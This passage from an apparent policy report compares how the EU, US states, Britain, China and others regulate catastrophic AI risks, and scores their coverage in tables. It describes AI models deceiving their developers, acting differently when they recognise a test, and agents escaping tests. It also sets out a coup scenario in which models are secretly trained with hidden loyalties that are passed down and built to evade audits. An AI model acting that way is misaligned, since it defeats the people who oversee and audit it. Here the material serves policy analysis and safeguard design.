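But the objection shows only that some rules should apply before release, not that a country like South Korea can make them work. Schwab and colleagues cite two views. One is that a developer can usually sell the same model everywhere and adjust only its paperwork, though rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to frontier models themselves, the kind Article 32 covers. The other is that the EU code's safety measures already apply to the model itself, and companies that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to build a different model for each market. If the second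 view is right, Koreans already benefit from the EU code, and Article 32 matters mostly for developers that haven't signed the code.

The case for governing deployment is strongest for loss of control within a country's own institutions. The damage an agent can do depends partly on the access an organisation gives it, so requiring human approval for critical actions is worthwhile even if the developer has tested the model well. The case is weak for CBRN uplift, because the knowledge is in the model and the attacker can be anywhere. Smaller states could still take other measures, such as checking who buys synthetic DNA, and could share incident reports with the EU's AI Office, which has the legal power to demand changes from a developer.

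### Coverage levels

Besides South Korea and Japan, the table includes Singapore and India because each has at least one provision that clearly names a catastrophic risk. Their scores are based on Schwab and colleagues' account of the documents. "Unclear" means that the account is not enough to determine the score.

| Risk | South Korea | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
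| Cyber offence | 2 | 1 | Unclear | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 1 | Unclear | 1 |
| Weight security | Unclear | 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Power concentration | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

South Korea's scores are the most open to dispute. Article 32 places a binding duty on developers to protect human life, but it doesn't name the risks. A general duty of this kind was not enough to give the EU a 3 for power concentration, so it isn't enough here, though anyone who thinks the duty obviously includes bioweapons would give South Korea a 3. The country reaches 2 through the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose legal task is to define and analyse such risks. The score for cyber offence is the least well supported of the three because it relies on the institute's list of risks and not on a description of its tests. A final notice that named the three risks would raise all three scores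 to 3.

Japan's scores come from the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 adopted under Japan's presidency in 2023. Under the code, developers should consider CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, and should secure model weights. Schwab and colleagues did not map non-binding international agreements, so their counts exclude the code. Japan also has an AI safety institute, and Japan's score would rise to 2 for any of these risks that the institute tests for.

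India gets a 2 for cyber offence because CERT-In collects reports of AI-assisted attacks. Singapore's government promised in its 2023 AI strategy to test frontier models itself. Doing so would raise its score for biological and chemical misuse to 2 if the tests cover weapons.

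## The near absence of power concentration

None of the regimes described so far has a binding rule that names power concentration. The EU's code of practice mentions it but doesn't define it. Researchers have described in some detail how a few people could use AI to take over a country, and several existing rules address parts of this problem under other names.

### How a small group could seize power

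*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

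AI workers could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers formally do. Robots trained to follow instructions might then carry out an order that soldiers could refuse, such as surrounding the legislature. The president wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Strikes would also lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

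Models could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems. He tells them to train the next model to seem loyal to its users while secretly serving him. That model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until a later model controls an army's drones. By then, the army's tests may not detect the loyalty, because the company's AI systems have designed the model to pass them. The process resembles the misalignment cycle, except that a person has chosen the hidden aim.

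In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. Automated research would reduce the work, but detection methods could also improve, and they do not claim to know which will happen faster.

The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. AI may not become as efficient as the brain, but if it did, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. Even with one million, whoever controlled these systems would have a larger staff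 than most governments have.

Safety measures can leave fewer people with access to advanced AI. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, it made misuse harder but also left a few organisations with a capability that others lacked. Within a company, a chief executive might exempt himself from restrictions that applied to everyone else. He could then use the best models to hide an AI system's loyalty to him from auditors with weaker tools.

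A leader could also gain power gradually. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With enough AI labour, a government could search every opposition politician's tax records for minor errors and prosecute only its opponents, and each prosecution might be lawful. Davidson and colleagues think the people involved would most plausibly start out wanting much less power than they ended up with.

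The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in 2025. The risks from obedient workers and hidden loyalties also depend on governments or armies deploying it widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so people willing to try clearly exist, but that record can't show how much AI would improve their chances. The argument is a better reason to take precautions that are easy to take now than to expect a coup by any particular date.

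Power concentration also doesn't depend on misalignment. A perfectly obedient model might be the most useful to someone seizing power. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a model pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend, so it would not cover a model that was doing exactly what the company's chief executive wanted.

### What existing rules touch

Schwab and colleagues counted five risk-assessment provisions on concentration of power across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The study's criteria suggest that most of these concern markets. A provision could qualify if it called for an assessment of dependence on a few model or computing providers, where that dependence could seriously damage the economy.

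Two risk-assessment provisions in the study come from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which promised in 2024 to monitor partnerships between companies that build or supply AI models. This monitoring might show that one company was gaining a dangerous lead, but it would show little about who inside the company could use its best model, or for what.

The summary of Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed superintelligence ban, quoted by WLRN, mentions AI that could overthrow the US government, but not politicians who might use AI to seize power. The ban would still deprive such politicians of the most powerful tools, but it wouldn't affect weaker systems that are good enough to monitor their opponents.

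The strongest binding limits on governments are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, although their stated purpose is to protect fundamental rights. They restrict the scraping of facial images, the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions, and the live identification of people from a distance. Schwab and colleagues count eight prohibitions of this kind, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample. These rules would make it harder for police to identify everyone at an opposition rally, although most EU prohibitions are conditional. Across all its jurisdictions, the study also found three prohibitions on AI replacing judges, who are among the people able to refuse a ruler.

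California's SB 53 touches on hidden loyalties in its security rules, which, in AGORA's copy of the act, mention "unauthorized modification" of unreleased model weights. That would cover an engineer who secretly retrained a model to favour a political faction, but it might not cover a chief executive, who could authorise the change. The act also requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it is unclear whether a model that deceived staff on the chief executive's orders would count as deceiving "the developer".

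### Exclusions for the state

Even without the exclusion of lawful federal activity, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover most seizures of power. The exclusion doesn't apply to unlawful federal acts or to anything a state government does.

However, people often disagree about what is lawful during a seizure of power. If a president invoked emergency powers to postpone an election, government lawyers would presumably call the decision lawful. A developer assessing the risk would then have to accept their view or contradict them.

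The EU's AI Act excludes systems put on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. South Korea's AI Framework Act has a similar exemption for AI used only for defence or national security. A company that sold the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army would still have to meet the EU Act's requirements for that model. A system built only for an intelligence service would be exempt, even though it could be especially dangerous if it were loyal to one official.

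Schwab and colleagues found similar exemptions across the jurisdictions they studied. Some states may have unpublished limits on military AI, but a secret limit is a weak safeguard against the officials who administer it, because nobody else would know if they broke it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 a contract dispute tested whether a company could limit a government's use of AI when the law did not. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and argued that a private company should not overrule the government on military matters.

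Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The two sides disagreed partly about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Anthropic argued that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at a scale existing law was not written for. A rule that permits every lawful use would permit this too, until Congress or the courts decided otherwise.

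Davidson and colleagues had recommended contract terms as a particularly practical safeguard, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms alone. The dispute supports this reasoning only narrowly, since the department could not make Anthropic accept new terms but could punish the company for refusing and buy from its competitors. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Contracts can evidently preserve some limits, but each limit depends on what one company can negotiate.

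The department's objection still has some merit. A chief executive who decides what an elected government may do with an important technology also holds a good deal of unchecked power. Congress could address both problems by writing the limits into law. The limits would then apply to every supplier, and a president could not remove them by changing contractors.

### Four explanations for the gap

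Governments may neglect power concentration partly because addressing it would mean regulating themselves. The exemptions for defence and national security fit this explanation. But governments do accept some limits on their own use of AI, as Article 5 and Brazil's rules for its courts show. The explanation also doesn't cover companies. Davidson and colleagues think hidden loyalties are most likely to come from leaders of AI projects, and a legislature could require audits of those projects without restricting any government agency.

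Another argument is that constitutions and competition law already deal with the problem. Coups are already illegal, and a competition authority can block a merger that would leave one dominant developer. But laws against coups only work if people enforce them. A court can declare an order unconstitutional, but the ruling has little effect if the army consists of machines that obey the president. Competition law doesn't address the concentration of power inside a company, and it wouldn't stop a government from merging all the leading developers into one national project.

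Power concentration is also hard to define and measure. Its early stages can look like ordinary lobbying, campaigning or law enforcement, and it has no threshold as easy to measure as 50 deaths. Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had established whether tampering with a model to give it hidden objectives was feasible in practice, so a legislator could reasonably hesitate to regulate it. However, lawmakers have written duties on loss of control without agreeing on a definition of that either. They could regulate specific conduct, such as secretly training a model to serve one person, without defining how much power is too much.

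Finally, companies seldom list power concentration in their safety frameworks, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that could escape control or automate research. SB 53 makes such frameworks compulsory, and its findings describe them as an existing industry practice. A legislature that starts from what companies already do is likely to overlook dangers from the people who run those companies. Outside its framework, Anthropic does instruct its Claude models not to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power, in a constitution published in January 2026, but the company can change that document whenever it likes.

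Governments' reluctance to regulate themselves explains the missing limits on armies and intelligence services fairly well. The influence of company frameworks better explains why no law requires developers to look for hidden loyalties.

### What a rule could require

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both companies and governments. Some would extend existing rules.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Closest existing rule |
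|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Independent experts examine the model, its training data and its code | Illinois's annual audit of compliance with the developer's framework |
| Protection against tampering | Several people review or approve changes to a model | Insider security in the EU's code |
| Limits on exclusive access | Staff, auditors and several public bodies can use the most capable systems | Britain's voluntary testing before release |
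| Logging of use | Records show who used a system, for what and with how much computing power | California's summaries of risks from internal use |
| Divided military control | No single person commands enough AI weapons for a coup | None in the regimes above |

An audit for hidden loyalties would need much more access than an ordinary safety test. Auditors would look for signs of a hidden objective inside the model and in its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code and its change history, since someone may have removed the incriminating lines. To detect later tampering, the developer could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, as soon as training ended. A change in the fingerprint would show that someone had altered the weights. An audit would still be needed, because the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already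 in the model when it was recorded.

Davidson and colleagues would set different limits on exclusive access for different AI capabilities. They would make AI for political strategy widely available, since it is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. Advanced hacking tools would go first to people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring. Few people would have military research tools, and several branches of government would oversee their use.

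Logging would help detect preparations for a coup, which may not be visible in any one conversation. Searching for software flaws, for example, looks much the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them. With logs, reviewers could compare a user's activity over several weeks with their official duties.

It also matters who receives the records. California's summaries of risks from internal use go confidentially to an office under the governor. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but it has no similar provision for the summaries. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing such information with legislators from all major parties, who have more reason than a president's or governor's own appointees to look for abuse.

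A rule that AI must obey the law would be harder to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a legislature may each claim that the law supports them. Developers could train models to defer to a court or committee, but its members could then seize power. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution and recommend testing models on a very large number of disputed and unlikely cases before governments rely on them.

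### Could the rules themselves centralise power?

A government that can inspect, license or suspend AI developers could use those powers to favour loyal companies and weaken critical ones. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is one example. The government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and the suspicion that it was singling the company out is already some reason for concern.

Davidson and colleagues share part of this worry. They recommend against merging frontier development into one national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might improve security and reduce the pressure to race, but it would leave no independent developer with enough expertise to check its models. Strict rules could have a similar effect if only the largest company could afford to comply.

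The objection is much stronger against some safeguards than others. A power to stop a model's development is dangerous if one official holds it. Requiring that official to persuade a judge first would reduce the danger but make the power slower to use. Audits and logs are harder to abuse because they don't let anyone command a model or close a company. They could still expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, so a law would have to limit what each recipient sees.

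A leader determined to seize power could first try to repeal the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they expect many such people to be opportunists who would act only if the means were already available. Repeal would also take time and attract attention, particularly if opposition parties and rival companies already relied on the information the rules gave them.

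## The regimes compared, risk by risk

The table below collects the coverage levels from the earlier sections, as of early December 2026. Level 3 means developers have a binding duty concerning the risk. Level 2 means a public body tests for or monitors the risk but has no power over developers. Level 1 means the risk appears only in soft law.

| Regime | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Weight security | Power concentration |
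|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| California, New York, Illinois | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| US federal government | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unclear |
| India | Unclear | 2 | 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

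The table uses "unclear" rather than 0 when the available account of a country's rules is not detailed enough for a score. It omits Connecticut, whose narrower law deals with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam in *United States*.

The EU and the three states have the same score for four risks, but the EU's rules apply to many more models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026. The EU presumes that such models pose systemic risk, while the state laws don't cover them. The state laws also impose lighter duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three laws, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

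### Contested scores

South Korea's scores of 2 would rise to 3 if its general duty to protect human life counted as covering risks it doesn't name. A coder who read the duty that way would also have to raise the EU's score for power concentration to 3 to be consistent.

China's scores of 2 would fall to 1 if Shanghai AI Laboratory counted as a state-funded developer. The US federal score for loss of control could rise to 2 if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, regularly tested for it. The US federal score for model-weight security could rise to 3 if the unenforced export rule of January 2025 counted.

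### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Only the EU and the three states give developers a binding duty on biological and chemical misuse. The American and British governments test models with the developers' consent. South Korean law tasks the country's institute with defining the risk. In Japan and Singapore, the risk appears only in soft law.

The EU's duty is wider than the states'. If a vaccine laboratory followed a model's advice and accidentally released a modified virus, the EU's code would apply because its CBRN category includes accidents. The state laws probably would not, since nobody made a weapon and the model did what its user asked.

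For cyber offence, coverage depends more on who directs the attack. The EU's code covers a large, sophisticated attack whether a criminal approves every step or an AI agent acts alone. The state laws cover only an attack without meaningful human oversight, so their score of 3 is the most misleading in the table. South Korea's draft notice could have a similar gap, because it covers only incidents that result from a malfunction or a similar cause. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover some attacks that people direct.

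Capability tests are less sensitive to whether a person or an AI agent directs an attack. When Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far a model gets through a simulated attack, the result helps assess both the risk that a criminal will use the model and the risk that an agent will act without permission. China's proposed export ban on AI that generates malicious code would also apply regardless of who or what directed the attack, but it would not apply inside China.

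### Loss of control

The state laws mainly treat loss of control as an outcome, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". They also cover one propensity that might lead to it, deception, by requiring developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them. The EU's code names the outcome and more of these propensities, including misalignment, power-seeking and collusion with other systems.

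Outside these regimes, the texts that name propensities do not bind developers. New South Wales asks its agencies to check systems for deception and self-preservation, and the White House Accord commits companies to monitor the alignment of their models. China's safety framework describes AI that acquires resources and copies itself. On this risk, India's guidelines name only a safeguard, human approval for critical actions.

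Britain's AI Security Institute has published more about capabilities, such as self-replication, than about propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, though it funds research on both. A replication test would detect a model that can copy itself but has no tendency to do so, but it might not detect a deceptive model that can't yet copy itself, even though that model's successor could be more dangerous.

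Propensities are harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office has hired METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, to help with this by supporting the Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. Evaluators also seem to have very little time to find behaviour that a model may be hiding. Schwab and colleagues cite their complaints that voluntary arrangements with developers allow days rather than weeks for testing.

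The state laws explicitly cover internal use, so they are a firmer basis than the EU's disputed rules for regulating a model that its developer never releases.

California's reporting rules are less protective. Apart from the deception clause, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. Two proposals in Congress would require earlier warning. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable. Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk", according to Baker Botts. The risks in the draft include a model escaping its developer's control.

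### Weight security

Nearly everyone who writes rules for frontier AI agrees that developers should protect their models. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including vetoed and pending bills, and was surprised that one of them, Anthropic's 2025 proposal, had no security measures. The other eight all did. But the security duties in force differ a good deal.

| | EU AI Act and code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
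| Weights covered | Those of models with systemic risk, unless a more capable model is free to download | Unreleased weights of large developers' frontier models |
| Attackers | At least insiders and capable groups that don't work for a state | Outsiders and staff, with no level of skill specified |
| Precautions | Listed measures, or others that achieve the same objective | Whatever the developer's own framework describes |
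| Reporting a theft that has hurt nobody | Probably required within five days | Not required in California |

"Unreleased weights" presumably include the weights of a model that the public can use but not download. The answer on EU reporting is an inference from the code's structure. The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate kind of incident from death, injury or damage, so a developer shouldn't be able to wait to report a theft until it has hurt someone.

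If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and quietly studied them for a year, California would not require the company to report the theft. A company that had signed the EU's code would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days of discovering it. But the code's minimum standard doesn't expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, so the company would not have been clearly required to prevent the theft.

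The EU's duty is still by far the stronger of the two, because a company can't meet it just by accurately describing weak precautions. The FRONTIER Act would fix the reporting gap in the United States by making unauthorised access to weights an incident in itself. Britain, China and Japan mention weight security only in guidance.

### Do regimes put misuse first?

By December 2026, regimes often named misalignment as well as misuse among the risks they addressed, and the leading AI laws required developers to address both. The claim that regimes address misuse but seldom misalignment remained partly true of testing.

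Every regime in the table with a known score for both biological misuse and loss of control names both risks. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, the same number of risk-assessment provisions mention CBRN uplift as mention loss of control, but nearly twice as many mention cyber risk. US federal documents are the main exception. Hung and colleagues found that about three times as many of them mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention AI pursuing its own goals. Their count ended in January 2026, before that summer's incidents prompted members of Congress to introduce bills.

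The claim is more accurate if "misalignment" means only a model's aims. Among rules backed by binding law, only the EU's code names misalignment itself. The states' clause on deception is the nearest equivalent.

The EU and the three states have binding duties covering both misuse and loss of control. In the states, the developer's duties apply more clearly when a model attacks a hospital by itself than when a criminal uses one to do so, which is close to the reverse of the claim that misuse is better covered. If ordinary criminal law counts too, misuse is still much better covered, because criminal law is better suited to harms with a human culprit.

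The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so misuse comes first in American federal testing. Britain's institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory test for both kinds of risk.

In official texts elsewhere, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, but only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and most provisions on safety testing didn't specify what counted as a pass. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven AI companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

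The risks that American measures address have changed since 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order named CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state bills of 2024 and early 2025 had a narrower core, which CSIS describes as CBRN weapons plus serious crimes and cyberattacks with limited human control. California's SB 53 added loss of control in September 2025, and bills in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York followed. Someone who read the state bills in early 2025 could reasonably have concluded that American legislators were neglecting loss of control, but that conclusion would have been wrong a year later.

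Proposals have continued to move in this direction. In a report covering events up to June 2026, CSIS found that "kill switch" duties had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. On 18 November, California published recommendations for AI safety legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap" (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. None of these proposals is law yet.

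The other half of the claim, that regimes concentrate on present harms, has held up better. Risk-assessment provisions in the twenty jurisdictions mention fundamental rights almost twice as often as either CBRN uplift or loss of control.

### Coverage and expert priorities

If lawmakers followed expert opinion, the risks that experts consider most serious would have the highest scores in the table. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

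For each risk, experts estimated the probability that harm over the next five years would fall at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did so first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, then assuming that both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or worldwide authoritarian "lock-in". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for misalignment and for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

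| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

In a separate question, all participants chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing them, and power centralisation second with 23.5%.

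Coverage follows these priorities fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, which score at least as high as any other risk in nearly every regime. Misalignment also has a high estimate, and loss of control, its nearest equivalent in the comparison, has similar coverage. Power concentration is the clear mismatch, because experts put it near the top on both questions but no regime scores more than 1 for it. Weight security can't be compared this way because the study had no separate category for the theft of weights.

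The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The study's definition of power centralisation includes unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, so some experts may have been thinking about wealthy technology companies rather than coups. "Dangerous capabilities" is also hard to match to a single risk, because it covers harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents.

The exact order means little because average severity for the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, and the confidence intervals for weapons and for power centralisation overlap heavily. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so some risks had as few as 34 raters.

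The probabilities are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, although these were for much larger disasters, in one case 800 million deaths. The ratings also predate the incidents of July 2026, which might have raised concern about misalignment.

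A legislature could not decide where to start from a ranking of dangers alone, even a perfect one. It would also need to know which measures work and what they cost, which the study didn't cover. A government could sensibly begin with a smaller risk that is cheap to reduce.

For most risks, experts in the study assigned the greatest responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Rules in the twenty jurisdictions divide responsibility differently. Schwab and colleagues found 43 evaluation provisions that apply to deployers and 40 that apply to model providers.

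## The retreat from safety language after 2024

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. These changes in language do not establish that governments had stopped worrying about misaligned AI and cared only about misuse, because a government's vocabulary and its work can change independently.

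### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. In its declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of possibly catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse and problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also referred to "alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act.

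Ministers were more specific at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Their statement described models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or copy themselves without permission.

The closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, in February 2025, was mostly about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and competitive markets, and named none of the five catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain both declined to sign it, for different reasons. Vice President Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement dealt too little with national security. The next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit, again without "safety" in the title.

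Summit declarations are weak evidence about national policy because they are not binding and each host chooses its own theme. The Paris statement did not withdraw anything governments had agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. Several of the most detailed official texts on loss of control came out after Paris. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025, and California's SB 53 and China's Framework 2.0 followed in September.

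### New names

The bodies that test AI models or coordinate the testing did not all change their names.

| Body | Name in 2024 | Later name | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| The same institute | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |
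| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
| American consortium | AI Safety Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | 2026 |
| Canadian institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | |
| Korean institute | Korea AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | |

The consortium brings together companies, universities and other organisations to work on measurement standards. It had grown to about 280 members by the time it changed its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. No group is devoted to cyberattacks or loss of control, although the groups on testing and on risks could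 take up either.

The American institute was renamed a second time because of an order Trump signed in September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but for now the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with almost the same description of the institute's role as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

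### Why word counts mislead

Word counts give a rough measure of the retreat. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) uses "safety" 15 times in its main text. The UK government's announcement of the network's new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses it twice, both times in the old name, and drops the word "risk".

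Yet neither text names a specific catastrophic risk. The mission statement refers only to the risks of advanced AI in general, so someone coding the texts for mentions of biological weapons or loss of control would find no change. The network did narrow its purpose, however. In 2024 its members wanted to understand risks and suggest ways to reduce them, whereas in 2025 they emphasised the science of measuring what AI systems can do. Better measurement helps with any of these risks, but others have to act on the results.

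TechCrunch made a similar count for Britain. It found that the government's growth plan, the Plan for Change, never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. These words would not be expected in a plan for economic growth, and the check did not compare it with an earlier plan of the same kind. A useful study would count terms in the same type of document over several years and record which dangers the text described.

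Because of Trump's order, a researcher who searched for "AI safety" after September 2026 would miss a US federal text about making "SI" safe, and could mistake a change in terminology for a change in policy.

### Britain's institute before and after

Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Just before it was renamed, its remit included AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

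Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave examples of what the institute would study, all of them forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The announcement did not mention loss of control, and it ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

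The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was moving away from safety and towards national security. On this evidence, "security" looks like a narrower remit than "safety".

But Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, he gave Parliament a fuller account in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He cited a warning from that year's International AI Safety Report that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. Although the announcement had not mentioned loss of control, the institute continued to study it and has teams for both alignment and control.

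The renaming also changed the institute's work, moving it away from bias, a present harm, and towards catastrophic risks and serious crime. Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through a research challenge on fairness and work on AI assurance. A move towards catastrophic risks isn't what one would expect if governments were losing interest in them.

The new name may also have protected the institute politically, though nobody can know whether it would have fared worse under the old one. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If he was right, the new name described its existing work in terms that ministers and defence officials would find easier to support.

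The name still did not protect the institute from pressure abroad. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with it, and reversed that decision only in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report described in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The request was a serious threat to the institute, which depends on voluntary access. It is unclear how many developers had complied.

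### America's institute before and after

The American government changed its rules as well as its language, ending developers' reporting duties when it revoked Executive Order 14110. In the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump described his predecessor's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its first new name in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. He kept the institute's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess international competition in AI and defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

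Lutnick's list of tasks did not include loss of control. The closest item was the search for hidden behaviour in foreign models, which concerns what a developer might have planted rather than what a model might do against its developer's wishes. However, he told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks" and named weapons and cyberattacks only as examples, which left room for other risks. In June 2025 an official could have argued that loss of control was not yet demonstrable. That argument became much weaker after agents broke out of their tests in July 2026, so the institute could probably test for loss of control without new instructions.

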